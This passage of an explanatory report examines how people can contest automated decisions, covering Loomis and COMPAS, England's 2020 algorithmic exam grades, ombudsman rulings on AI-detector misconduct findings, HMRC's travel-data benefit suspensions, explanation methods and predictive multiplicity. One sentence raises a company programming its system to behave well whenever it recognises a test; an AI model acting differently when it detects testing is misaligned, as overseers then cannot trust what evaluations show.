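Loomis also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. He had to prove that the sentencing judge had relied on his sex as a factor, and the court held that he had not. The judge had mentioned the scores among other factors, but later said he would have passed the same sentence without them. A defendant would find it very hard to prove otherwise, because the only direct evidence of how much a score influenced a judge is the judge's own account.

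The court did impose conditions on future use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and reports containing them must carry warnings, including that the weighting is secret and that the scores describe groups of offenders. These conditions limit the harm a bad score can do, but they do not make it easier for a defendant to show that his own score is bad.

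Smith and the Wisconsin judges dealt with a similar problem, since neither the teachers nor Loomis could inspect how their scores were calculated. But the Houston district could dismiss a teacher because of her score, while Loomis's judge also had his criminal record and the facts of the offence. That distinction is sensible if the other evidence would have led to the same sentence, but it seems odd to assume that a score made no difference if it mattered enough to put in front of a judge.

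### Grades for exams that nobody sat

The government cancelled England's summer 2020 school exams because of the pandemic. Students still needed grades, but nobody could know what they would have achieved. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked each school to propose a grade for every student and to rank the students in each subject. Its model predicted the spread of grades at each school from the school's past results and its current students' earlier attainment, then assigned those grades in rank order. If the model predicted two A grades in a subject, the top two students received them. For very small groups, it used the grades the schools had proposed.

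Ofqual tested the model on results from 2019. Schools had not ranked their students that year, so the test ranked them by their exam results. This made the task easier than the real one, where the ranking came from teachers' judgement.

On 13 August students received their results for A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places. About 39% of the grades were lower than the schools had proposed. Only schools could appeal, not students. A school could argue that someone had used the wrong data or made an administrative error, or that its past results were a poor guide to this year's students. It could not appeal because its teachers had ranked a student too low, or because a student believed she would have done better.

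The rules confined appeals to mistakes that somebody could demonstrate. This had some logic, because without an exam paper to mark again, an appeals panel could have compared the grade only with other people's opinions of the student. Ministers promised at the last minute that students could also rely on their mock exams, but schools run mocks in very different ways. Ofqual published criteria for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

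Two days later it abandoned the model's grades, and students received the higher of the school's proposed grade and the calculated grade. No court had ruled the model unlawful, and no appeal body had worked through the disputed grades. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, referred to the anguish the results had caused, the damage to public confidence, and the burden appeals would place on schools. The model's grades were dropped because the public would not accept them, and nobody had applied either the unsafety test or the proof-of-error test.

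The replacement also had faults. Teachers' proposed grades were far more generous overall than the results of earlier years, which is why a model had been used. Some students must have received better grades than they would have earned in an exam, but nobody can identify them or the students whom the model had marked down unfairly.

### Rulings on AI detectors

The OIA, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, puts the burden of proving misconduct on the university. It published summaries of six complaints involving AI on 15 July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. They include those about the autistic student and the oral examination described earlier.

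In these cases the OIA asked whether the university had followed a fair procedure and given adequate reasons. It did not try to work out who had written the work. This approach is close to the unsafety test, because a student can succeed without persuading the OIA that she is innocent.

In one complaint to the OIA, Turnitin had flagged an international student's assignment, and the university had found both unauthorised use of AI and collusion with another person. The OIA considered the collusion finding reasonable because the evidence showed that someone had given more help than the proofreading policy allowed. But the university had not shown what led it to conclude that the student had used AI. It said the student had admitted in an oral examination to translating and paraphrasing with AI, whereas the transcript recorded only that the student had used Google to find synonyms. It had not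 asked for drafts, though its procedures said it would, or considered whether the detector might be less reliable for people writing in a second language. The OIA recommended that the university consider the allegations afresh.

Another student had submitted an essay that cited works that did not exist. The student blamed poor record-keeping and produced the real sources and earlier drafts. Fake references are better evidence than a detector score, and the university gave them a lot of weight. Its decision may well have been right, but the OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why the drafts and the student's explanation were unconvincing. The university agreed to reconsider.

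The OIA did not side with every student. One student told examiners during an oral examination that AI had helped with a dissertation, but had not declared this on the submission form. The OIA found the university's decision reasonable because the university had looked at the student's notes and responses and applied a clear policy. In another case, an MBA student used an AI detector to argue that AI had written part of the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied this, and the OIA did not uphold the complaint.

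Universities can learn from these rulings how to reach findings that withstand a complaint. The OIA advises them to tell students in writing what they may have done wrong, send them the detector's report, and ask how they prepared the work. If a university relies on a file's metadata, it should explain what it infers from the data and let the student respond. In the case of the autistic student, the OIA accepted that the panel had looked beyond the detector and compared the essay with other work, but the student had not seen some of the evidence used in that comparison. In the case about the oral examination, the OIA found that the university had shared none of its evidence beforehand.

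Six summaries are too few to show how students usually fare, and the OIA chose which complaints to publish. A student may still not benefit when the OIA sends a case back, and the summaries give a final result for only one of the students whose cases were sent back, the autistic student. The OIA's *System under strain highlighted*, on its work in 2025, reports that AI had not been an area of rapid growth in complaints.

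A university can also set a firmer rule in advance, that it will drop any case in which a detector's result is the only evidence. RNZ (2025) quotes a deputy vice-chancellor of the Australian Catholic University as saying that the university immediately dropped any case that rested solely on Turnitin's detector, and that it dismissed about a quarter of all misconduct referrals after investigation. Under such a rule, the student does not have to prove anything about the detector. The university will miss some students who cheated, but only when it has no other evidence against them.

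### Travel records and child benefit

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), also pays child benefit, which normally goes only to people living in the UK. In 2024 it ran a pilot that used Home Office travel data to look for parents who had moved abroad, and in August 2025 it began a much larger rollout. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes both in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

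The data came mainly from information that airlines collect before departure, which could not establish where anybody lived. They included people who booked a flight and never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC used only flight data at first, so someone could appear to have left for good after flying out and coming home by ferry, or after returning to Northern Ireland through Dublin and driving across the border.

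HMRC knew about some of these weaknesses. In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records first and removed people who were evidently still working in the UK. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. By October 2025 it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and written to ask them for proof of residence.

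HMRC gave claimants a month to reply and asked for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a doctor's summary. Anyone recorded as travelling to most other European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. If a claimant did not respond, HMRC ended the payments. An eligible parent therefore lost this income first and then had to prove that she had never moved, even though HMRC's own payroll system held evidence that might have settled the matter.

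HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually. But the staff were acting on a match produced by software, without the check that had corrected many of the software's mistakes, so their involvement added little protection.

HMRC stopped opening new cases after calls from claimants rose in October and journalists and MPs took up the issue. No court or tribunal halted the rollout. HMRC reintroduced a simpler payroll check, which led it to restore 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November, and let other claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, reported in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that about 14,400 of the 23,700 cases completed by 27 July (61%) had turned out to be eligible. In Northern Ireland, the figure was 744 of 826 (90%).

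Even these figures depend on what counted as proof. The National Audit Office calculated that HMRC had classed 54% of the cases it investigated in the pilot as ineligible, but only 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributed the difference to the telephone confirmations, which the auditors thought had probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some people who were abroad may therefore have kept their payments by saying that they were not. But the stricter pilot could have classed eligible people as ineligible, since a parent who never opened the letter would lose her benefit wherever she lived. The number of people classed as ineligible in the rollout also fell, from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, as claimants sent in more evidence and asked HMRC to reconsider.

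HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with the payroll check back at the beginning, and it now gives people a month to respond before it suspends payments. Marks reports that the claimant was ineligible in almost half of the first 650 completed cases. That is better targeting if it lasts, though HMRC had opened almost 4,100 cases by then and most were unfinished. The new procedure also makes HMRC's errors much less harmful, because an eligible parent who replies in time never loses a payment.

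### Why some challengers won

| Dispute | What the output could not show | Who suffered if evidence was missing | Evidence that was missing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income in each fortnight | Recipients at first, then the government | Payslips or employers' records | Tribunal set aside individual debts; government conceded in court |
| *Ewert* | Risk posed by an Indigenous prisoner | Prison service under the statute; Ewert under the constitution | Research on Indigenous prisoners | Declaration only |
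| Houston | A teacher's contribution | School district, at an early stage of the case | A way to check the calculation | Claim could go to trial; district settled |
| *Loomis* | Whether he would reoffend | Loomis | Weighting of the answers | Court upheld the sentence |
| 2020 grades | Results of cancelled exams | Students | Exam papers | Ofqual withdrew the grades |
| OIA complaints | Who wrote the work | Universities | Proper examination of drafts and explanations | Several cases went back for reconsideration |
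| Child benefit | Where the parent lived | Parents | Payroll checks and return journeys | HMRC restored most payments |

Amato won with the help of a statute that let the government recover money only if a debt existed. Wisconsin law gave the sentencing judge wide discretion, so Loomis had to show that the judge had misused it, and he lost. The seriousness of the decisions does not explain these results. If reviewers had weighed the harm of each mistake, as the formula for the two tests suggests, a prison sentence should have needed firmer support than a debt of A$2,750.

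A challenger therefore does best when the law sets a condition that the institution must meet before it acts, such as proving misconduct or taking reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. She can then argue that the institution has not met that condition, without having to prove the correct answer. If the rules instead give the institution broad discretion and allow only a few objections, the lack of evidence will usually count against her. The seven disputes illustrate this pattern but do not establish it, particularly as three ended with the institution backing down.

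A larger collection of cases suggests that access to evidence matters too. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025 and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about the system. Of the 120 disputes that had finished, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. A detailed explanation of the decision made no visible difference to people who had no way of checking it.

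The gap is striking, but it does not show that access caused the victories. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. Defendants may settle once damaging documents emerge. Stewart discusses these selection effects at length and makes no causal claim. The success rates are also far too high to represent complaints in general, since most people who receive an unfavourable decision never sue or complain to a regulator.

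Stewart's method of classifying cases probably widens the gap. When it was unclear whether a challenger had access, the case was coded as partial access if the challenger could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as no access if the claim was general. People with specific claims are more likely to win whether or not they have access. One researcher did all the coding. When Stewart recoded 50 cases two weeks later, 47 got the same access rating, which shows consistency but not that a second person would have agreed.

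Some of Stewart's classifications look doubtful. Stewart counts six failed claims against online platforms as cases with full access to evidence, and attributes their failure to Section 230, an American statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post. But one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, reached the US Supreme Court on a motion to dismiss, before Twitter had to disclose how its algorithms worked, and the court decided it on grounds other than Section 230.

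The group without access is also small, with only 11 finished cases. Even if these were a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 41%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A separate table in the paper counts 13 finished cases without access. Another 48 disputes were still going on, 17 of them without access. In the extreme case where all 17 succeeded and all 31 unfinished cases with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it, so the comparison could still change considerably.

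The one challenge that succeeded without access was over California's unemployment benefits in 2021. According to Stewart, the state reversed mass lockouts of claimants after a public outcry and pressure from legislators. Students in England got their grades changed in much the same way in 2020. A single person with a wrong score can't count on that kind of public pressure.

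## Which evidence can overturn a decision when the true answer is missing?

Someone who challenges an automated decision on her own needs evidence that bears on her case. Institutions often offer her an explanation of the decision, which can help her look for a mistake but rarely shows that the decision was wrong. Evidence of errors in her data, or of facts the system never considered, is usually much more useful.

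### Three ways to explain a model

A model trained on thousands of past cases may contain no rules that a person could read, so researchers have developed methods that explain a decision by changing the input and observing how the output changes.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining a decision by describing a small change to the person's data that would have led to a different decision. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her it would have approved her at £45,000. They argued that counterfactual explanations would help people understand and contest decisions, and that a lender could provide them without revealing how its model works.

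LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the person's data, runs the model on each one, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula gives each piece of information a weight. A positive weight for income means that a higher income raises the model's estimate for similar people.

An anchor is a set of conditions that almost always determines the model's decision, whatever else changes. If a model refuses nearly every similar applicant who has an overdrawn account and wants a loan of more than three years, those two facts are an anchor, and changing an applicant's other details would rarely get her the loan.

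### When an explanation clashes with common sense

A person can compare an explanation with what she knows about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three rules of thumb: very similar people should get the same decision, some facts should count in only one direction, and some facts should be enough to settle a case. All three have exceptions. A lender may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only one of them can legally sign the contract, and any cut-off will separate some people who are nearly identical. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even if a rule holds and the model breaks it, this shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case.

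Their loan example uses data on 1,000 people, 700 of them good credit risks. One of their models refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved them for 1,382. This looks absurd, because a larger loan should not be easier to repay.

If the applicant is no more likely to repay the larger loan, the refusal at 1,344 and the approval at 1,382 cannot both be correct on the evidence. But the approval may be the mistake. The lender could admit the inconsistency, correct its model to refuse both amounts, and uphold the original refusal.

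Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with an artificial model. In a loan version of their example, each applicant's score, between 0 and 1, equals her true chance of repaying, and the lender wants to approve everyone whose chance is above 0.5. The model wrongly estimates this chance as twice the score when the score is below 0.5, and as 2 minus twice the score otherwise.

| Score | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct on the evidence? |
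|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 24% | 48% | Refuse | Yes |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | No |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Yes |
| 0.65 | 65% | 70% | Approve | Yes |
| 0.74 | 74% | 52% | Approve | Yes |
| 0.76 | 76% | 48% | Refuse | No |

The applicant refused with a score of 0.24 learns that the model would have approved her at 0.26. The two cases are almost identical and deserve the same decision, so the model is wrong about one of them, in this case the approval at 0.26. The applicant refused at 0.76 learns that she would have been approved at 0.74, and her refusal is wrong. Neither applicant can tell from the explanation alone whether her own refusal was the mistake.

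LIME can establish even less. Around 0.60, the model's estimate falls as the score rises, when it should rise too, so LIME gives the score a negative weight. Yet the model correctly approves everyone nearby. If LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, a weight with the wrong sign shows that some estimates are inaccurate, but every decision may still be right.

With anchors, the result depends on whom the rule of thumb covers. In the credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found an anchor for refusal that applied to 83 people, ten of whom also met a rule of thumb for approval. If the approval rule is sound, the model was wrong about those ten, but the person who received the explanation may not be one of them. If she is, she could have shown that her refusal was wrong from the rule and her own details, without the anchor.

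Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a nearby error is not enough to overturn a decision, since most models make errors somewhere. This is right for the proof-of-error test but a little too strict for the unsafety test, because a counterfactual can narrow the error down to one of two decisions. If nothing suggests which of the two is wrong, the refusal has about an even chance of being the mistake, which raises serious doubt about it.

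A reviewer can usually also find out how often the model is wrong. The model that refused the loan of 1,344 was right about only 68% of the people in the test data, which is less accurate than approving everybody would have been. The error rates that Freiesleben and colleagues report imply that about 37 of the 70 people it refused were good risks. They had let this model overfit, meaning that it learned accidental details of its training data, so it is not typical of what a careful lender would use. But its error record would still give a reviewer a better reason to doubt the refusal than the odd result for the larger loan.

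### Errors in the person's data

Besides disagreement between equally good models, Freiesleben and colleagues identify two kinds of evidence that bear directly on the decision: wrong data about the person, and true information the system did not consider.

To use wrong data as evidence, the challenger proves the correct values and the institution runs them through the same model. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant on the data the lender used, *x̃*, but approves her on her true data, *x*. By Theorem 5 in the paper, if the model's decisions are correct on the evidence, the original refusal was not. The paper assumes that the model decides correctly for everyone, but the proof only needs it to decide correctly on her true data.

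A lender can hardly dispute that assumption without arguing that its own model is unreliable, but the assumption can still be false. Suppose the applicant in the credit example had really asked for 1,382 and a clerk had typed 1,344. Correcting the figure would turn the refusal into an approval, but only because the model treats larger loans absurdly. It still seems fair to hold the lender to its model, since it would have lent her the money if the clerk had typed the right number.

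The applicant first has to discover the error. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has wrongly recorded her debts as too high for her income. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake only if it happened to include that ratio, so they recommend asking her to check her record. This works well for a short file. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a person may have to check tens of thousands of items, and then an explanation that includes her income at least gives her a place to start.

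An applicant can sometimes show that a recorded value is wrong without establishing the right one. Suppose a lender's file records a self-employed applicant's income as £24,000, her accounts are consistent with any figure from £28,000 to £36,000, and the model would approve her at £30,000 or more. The refusal is unsafe, because the lender might well have approved her if it had seen the accounts. Under the proof-of-error test, she must also show that her income was probably at least £30,000.

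Wrong data can therefore meet both tests. If the corrected data lead to the same refusal, the error normally meets neither test, unless she also has a reason to distrust the model.

### Facts that the system never considered

A student accused of using AI may have early drafts, handwritten notes or a version history, none of which the detector took into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence if it would change the decision. New information *e* overrules a finding of cheating if the probability of cheating is above the cut-off given the original data *x*, but not given *x* and *e* together. The finding can then be incorrect even if it was correct given what the university first knew.

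Their argument for reversing such a finding rests on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which is that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them. Theorem 6 is meant to support this principle. According to the theorem, the best possible model of the original data plus the new facts will, on average, make no more decisions that are wrong in outcome than the best possible model of the original data alone. The idea is that a decision-maker can always ignore extra information, so having it should do no harm.

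As stated, the theorem holds only if the cut-off is 50%. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, the detector flagged 95 honest students and 400 cheats. Suppose 60% of the honest students can produce a convincing draft but only 20% of the cheats can, and the university punishes a student only if it is more than 80% sure. Based on the detector alone, each flagged student is 81% likely to have cheated, so the university punishes them all. Once it considers drafts, the probability of cheating is 58% for students who have one and 89% for those who do not, so it punishes only the students without a draft.

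| Evidence used | Honest students punished | Cheats cleared | Wrong decisions | Harm if punishing an honest student counts as 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 95 | 0 | 95 | 380 |
| Detector and drafts | 38 | 80 | 118 | 232 |

The extra evidence has increased the number of wrong decisions but reduced the harm by more than a third, if punishing an honest student is four times as bad as clearing a cheat. An 80% cut-off makes sense only with that weighting. The theorem should be stated in terms of harm instead of mistakes, and then it supports the principle at any cut-off.

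The assumption of a best possible model is a bigger problem in practice. Nobody has a model that takes both the detector's score and a student's drafts as input. The 60% and 20% figures are invented, and to measure them a university would need drafts from students it knew were honest and from students it knew had cheated. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this difficulty and say that the roles are then reversed, because the person has to explain why the new evidence matters, and the two sides often end up negotiating.

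The student also chooses what to submit. If she has ten saved versions of her essay and sends only the three that look best, the reviewer does not have all the evidence, and the principle is a reason to ask for the rest. An honest student's drafts also become less convincing as cheats fake theirs more often.

A draft meets the unsafety test if it might reasonably have changed the finding. To show that the finding is probably wrong, the flagged student needs evidence that honest students produce more than 4.2 times as often as cheats do (400 ÷ 95). The drafts in this example don't meet this standard, because honest students produce them only three times as often. A detailed version history might be enough, and would then meet both tests.

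An example from Huang and Grote shows how the tests differ, though they use it for a different purpose. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, apparently because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and patients with it tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue does not apply to him. His diagnosis makes the prediction unsafe but does not prove it wrong, because thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction may be right for a different reason.

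### Decisions that depend on a forbidden trait

Huang and Grote discuss three types of failure: discrimination, errors in data or calculation, and cases like Yaojun's, in which a generally accurate model has learned a pattern that does not fit the individual. Counterfactual explanations are most useful against discrimination. They are an inefficient way to find data errors, and using them to challenge a badly fitting pattern takes expert knowledge.

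Suppose an employer's software rejects an applicant but would have offered her an interview if her record had described her as white, with everything else the same. As in the loan example, either the rejection or the hypothetical interview could be the mistake. But the reviewer does not need to know which, because the employer was not allowed to rely on race at all and the counterfactual shows that its software did.

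This kind of evidence can easily meet the unsafety test. Whether it meets the proof-of-error test depends on what the challenger has to prove. It can show that the employer broke the rule against using race, but not that she was good enough for an interview.

In real cases, a counterfactual seldom settles whether a decision was discriminatory. Employers screened Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, out of low-skill service jobs because of personality tests, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. A counterfactual could show that better test results would have got him an interview, but he would still need to show that his illness had lowered his results and did not matter for the work. A model can also discriminate by race without any record of it, for example by using postcodes in a segregated city, and then there is no race entry for a counterfactual to change.

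Checking for every possible form of discrimination soon takes many tests, because traits have to be changed together as well as one at a time. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With two forbidden traits there are three combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

An institution that chooses which explanations to give can leave out the embarrassing ones. An employer could truthfully tell an applicant that he would have got the job with another year of experience, without mentioning that he would also have got it if he had been white. Huang and Grote therefore want the person affected by the decision to choose which changes to test.

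### A right to question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting a person ask the model a limited number of her own "what if" questions. They would limit the number because enough answers might let somebody reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Since many people would not know what to ask, they also suggest providing case workers who understand the model, the law and the subject. For instance, a case worker who knew Behm's medical history could have suggested asking what difference the personality test made.

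Stewart sets out a similar right in more detail. A person would have 30 days after an unfavourable decision to request access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her data. The institution would have to run them on the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the reviewer would presume in her favour. She would see the scores but not how the model works. If a change that ought to be irrelevant made a large difference, she would not win automatically, but she would have grounds for an appeal and the institution would have to justify the difference.

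In Stewart's example, a hiring system rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and replacing "J2EE, SOAP" with the newer programming tools "Spring Boot, REST" raises it to 0.69. The first result suggests age discrimination, although a later graduation date could also indicate more recent training. The second is much weaker evidence of age discrimination, because the newer tools are different skills that an employer may reasonably want.

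With so many attempts, people will also find large differences by chance. Stewart estimates that about 8% of alterations would move a person's ranking by more than 20 percentile points. Someone who tried 50 unrelated alterations would expect to find about four such shifts and would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. The proposed threshold is lower, at 15 points, so more alterations would pass it. A chance shift does little harm if it only starts a review, but it would be a poor reason to overturn a decision. A reviewer should also see the alterations that made no difference.

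An accused student could use the same right differently, by running essays she wrote under supervision through the detector. If it flagged three out of 20, her personal false-alarm rate would be about 15%, compared with the 1% that the university assumed. With the other figures from the essay example unchanged, a flag against her would be about 78% likely to be wrong. Twenty essays is a small sample, and her true rate could be as low as 3%, but even then the flag would be 42% likely to be wrong. These results would be strong evidence that the finding is unsafe, and close to proof of error.

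### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Stewart expects few people to use the right. Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit reports, equivalent to about 4% of consumers who use credit, and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. From these figures, Stewart estimates that testing would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of running the system. The comparison is optimistic, because checking one entry in a credit report is simpler than keeping old versions of a model, running dozens of tests and deciding whether each difference was justified. Case workers would add to the cost.

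The objection about secrecy is weaker, since the person sees only results. Fifty answers reveal very little about a model with dozens of inputs, though a group of applicants could pool their answers. To prevent this, Stewart would look for suspicious patterns and allow each person only ten queries a month across all her applications. At that rate, the 50 tests would take five months, which does not fit well with the promise of evidence within days or weeks.

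Whether people could game the system depends on what it measures. A loan applicant who learns that the model approves incomes above £30,000 has to earn more or lie, and the lender can check for lies. But a job applicant can easily replace one phrase with another, and a student who could test an essay on a detector without limit could revise AI-written text until it passed. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people are better able to exploit such knowledge, which could increase inequality.

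Stewart replies that civil rights groups in the United States have tested landlords since 1968, using pairs of applicants who differ only in a trait such as race, and that the predicted gaming never happened. This history is only partly reassuring, because those testers were trying to detect discrimination and did not want to rent the flats. For fraud detection, where criminals would gain most from the answers, Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run the tests.

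A company could also cheat by programming its system to behave well whenever it recognises a test, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections, with penalties for treating test queries differently from real ones.

### Checking a decision against written rules

All these methods try to estimate whether the decision was right. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes checking whether the decision followed the rules, which can have a definite answer even if the right outcome is unknown. The institution would write down in advance, in a form a computer can check, every legal and consumer-protection requirement its system must meet. When someone contests a decision, a program checks the record of that decision against these requirements.

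Their example is the German airline Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The competition authority cleared Lufthansa, but did not accept that the algorithm's involvement made any difference to the company's responsibility. Aler Tubella and colleagues turn the authority's concerns into two rules:

- The airline must sell all the cheaper seats on a flight before it offers more expensive ones.
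- Prices for a class of seat must stay within 30% of its average on the same route and day over the previous five years.

The airline can check these rules without knowing what the fare should have been. It needs records of which seats were on sale at what price and when each class sold out. If the system keeps learning while in use, the airline also needs the version that set the price.

The method depends on the quality of its list of rules. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect it to work best where the regulations are clear and concern the system's own behaviour. They also suggest that once a regulator has approved the rules, an institution could have a complaint dismissed by showing that it followed them. This is dangerous if the list is incomplete. A lender whose rules don't require it to confirm an applicant's identity could refuse her because of somebody else's debt and still show full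 compliance.

Henin and Le Métayer's 2021 system, Algocate, helps people produce arguments for and against a decision. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, the system needs a complete logical statement of the rules and a ranking of how strong the possible arguments are. If a high detector score is a reason to find cheating under one university rule, and a convincing draft is a reason not to under another, a program cannot settle the case until somebody decides which reason is stronger. For essays and loans, writing down all such rankings may be impossible, since a lender that could state exactly who deserves a loan would have little need for a model that learns from past borrowers.

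Incomplete rules can still be useful if nobody treats compliance as proof that the decision was right. A university could turn the student ombudsman's advice on AI cases into such rules. If the university broke one, its finding could be unsafe, but the breach would not show who wrote the essay. A broken rule meets the proof-of-error test only if the rule determines the result, as a price limit does.

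## What does it show if equally good models disagree about a person?

A lender can train two models on the same past borrowers that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one applicant. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. An applicant refused by one model could argue that the refusal was arbitrary, because the lender could just as easily have used the other. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as a reason to reverse a decision, along with wrong data and overlooked facts. The applicant can cite disagreement without finding anything the lender missed, but what it proves is less clear than with the other two grounds.

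### Why equal accuracy allows different answers

When developers train a model, some of their choices reflect knowledge of the subject, such as which type of model to use. Others are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the random steps in training. Any of these choices can change which people the model gets wrong without changing the total number of errors.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people in four groups of 25. Each of four models of the same simple type is wrong about a different group and right about the other three. All four models are therefore 75% accurate, but any two disagree about 50 people, and every person gets a wrong answer from one of the models.

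When two models disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If each is wrong about 5% of people, they can disagree about at most 10%, and this limit falls as the models become more accurate.

### How often models disagree

Marx and colleagues also trained simple models on published data about American defendants scored by COMPAS, the program used in Eric Loomis's case. One model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction from the best one, though the models were not necessarily evenly divided about them.

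A more recent prison study found less disagreement. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They trained 78 models of similar accuracy as possible replacements and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a person 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and most of the others had scores close to the cut-off.

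In theory, 78 models that each misjudge a third of people could agree as little as 55% of the time. The Catalan models agreed much more than that because they mostly made the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements for the models may have contributed to this agreement. For example, they accepted only models in which progress in rehabilitation lowers a prisoner's score.

Two models can give everyone the same yes-or-no answer and still differ widely on one person's risk. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two such models put a person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. A lender with a 20% cut-off would accept that person under the first model and refuse them under the second. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), two similarly accurate models, built in the same way from slightly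 different historical data, placed over 70% of applicants to a selective American university in different tenths of the scale.

### The least possible chance of error

Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying choices such as the random seed, and 70 of them refuse an applicant while 30 grant her the loan. Theorem 4 in Freiesleben and colleagues' paper gives a minimum for the chance that a model drawn at random from that procedure is wrong about her on the evidence. If *s* is the share of models that refuse, then

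Pr(a randomly drawn model is wrong) ≥ min(*s*, 1 − *s*).

The proof takes two lines:

- If refusing her is correct, the models that grant the loan are wrong, and their share is 1 − *s*.
- If granting the loan is correct, the models that refuse are wrong, and their share is *s*.

The chance of error is 30% if refusing her the loan is correct and 70% if granting it is correct, so it is at least the smaller share whichever answer is correct.

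Strictly, *s* is the share among all the models the procedure could produce, and 100 models give only an estimate of it. If 30 of them grant the loan, the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 40%. Small samples also tend to understate the disagreement. If all the possible models are evenly split over an applicant and a lender trains only ten, the minority side will average 38% of those ten instead of 50%.

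The models must also be a random sample. Otherwise, an applicant who could train thousands of models might eventually find one that approved her, and a lender could keep only the models that agreed with its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the lender to draw the models at random from the plausible, high-performing ones, without using the applicant's data. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes a related problem in fairness testing, where design choices can give one model very different scores, so somebody could "hack" the measure.

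The theorem does not apply to the conflicting detectors in Orion Newby's case. There is no evidence that the three were equally accurate, and his parents chose two of them, so nobody could calculate a chance of error by counting how many detectors gave each result.

Usually only the institution can run this test, because it has the training data. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) warns that training many copies of a model can be an unreasonable burden for a company, although it mentions a less demanding approximation. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, because the developer only has to retrain the model and a simple version of the test can be enough. Retraining is probably manageable for a loan model that trains in minutes, but could be impractical for a very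 large one.

### Why the bound does not settle the applicant's case

The smaller of two shares can never exceed 50%, so the theorem alone cannot show that a decision is more likely wrong than right, as a proof-of-error test on the balance of probabilities requires. But a 30% chance of error could meet the unsafety test if wrongly keeping the decision would cause enough harm.

To judge how likely her refusal is to be wrong, a reviewer has to know how often the majority of models is right. Even the 30% doesn't measure this, because it describes a model drawn at random, and the lender used a particular model that refused her. The 70 models that refuse her are either all right or all wrong, depending on whether refusal is the correct decision.

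Suppose that when models split 70 to 30 over a person, the majority is right 80% of the time. If the lender's model is one of 70 that refuse an applicant, the refusal is 20% likely to be wrong. If it is one of only 30 that refuse her, the refusal is 80% likely to be wrong. The theorem gives 30% in both cases. Disagreement between models could therefore meet the proof-of-error test if the lender's model is in the minority, but only with a further premise about how often the majority is right. An applicant should ask how many models would have refused her, because the measure that Freiesleben and colleagues propose gives only the size of the minority, not whether most models were for or against her.

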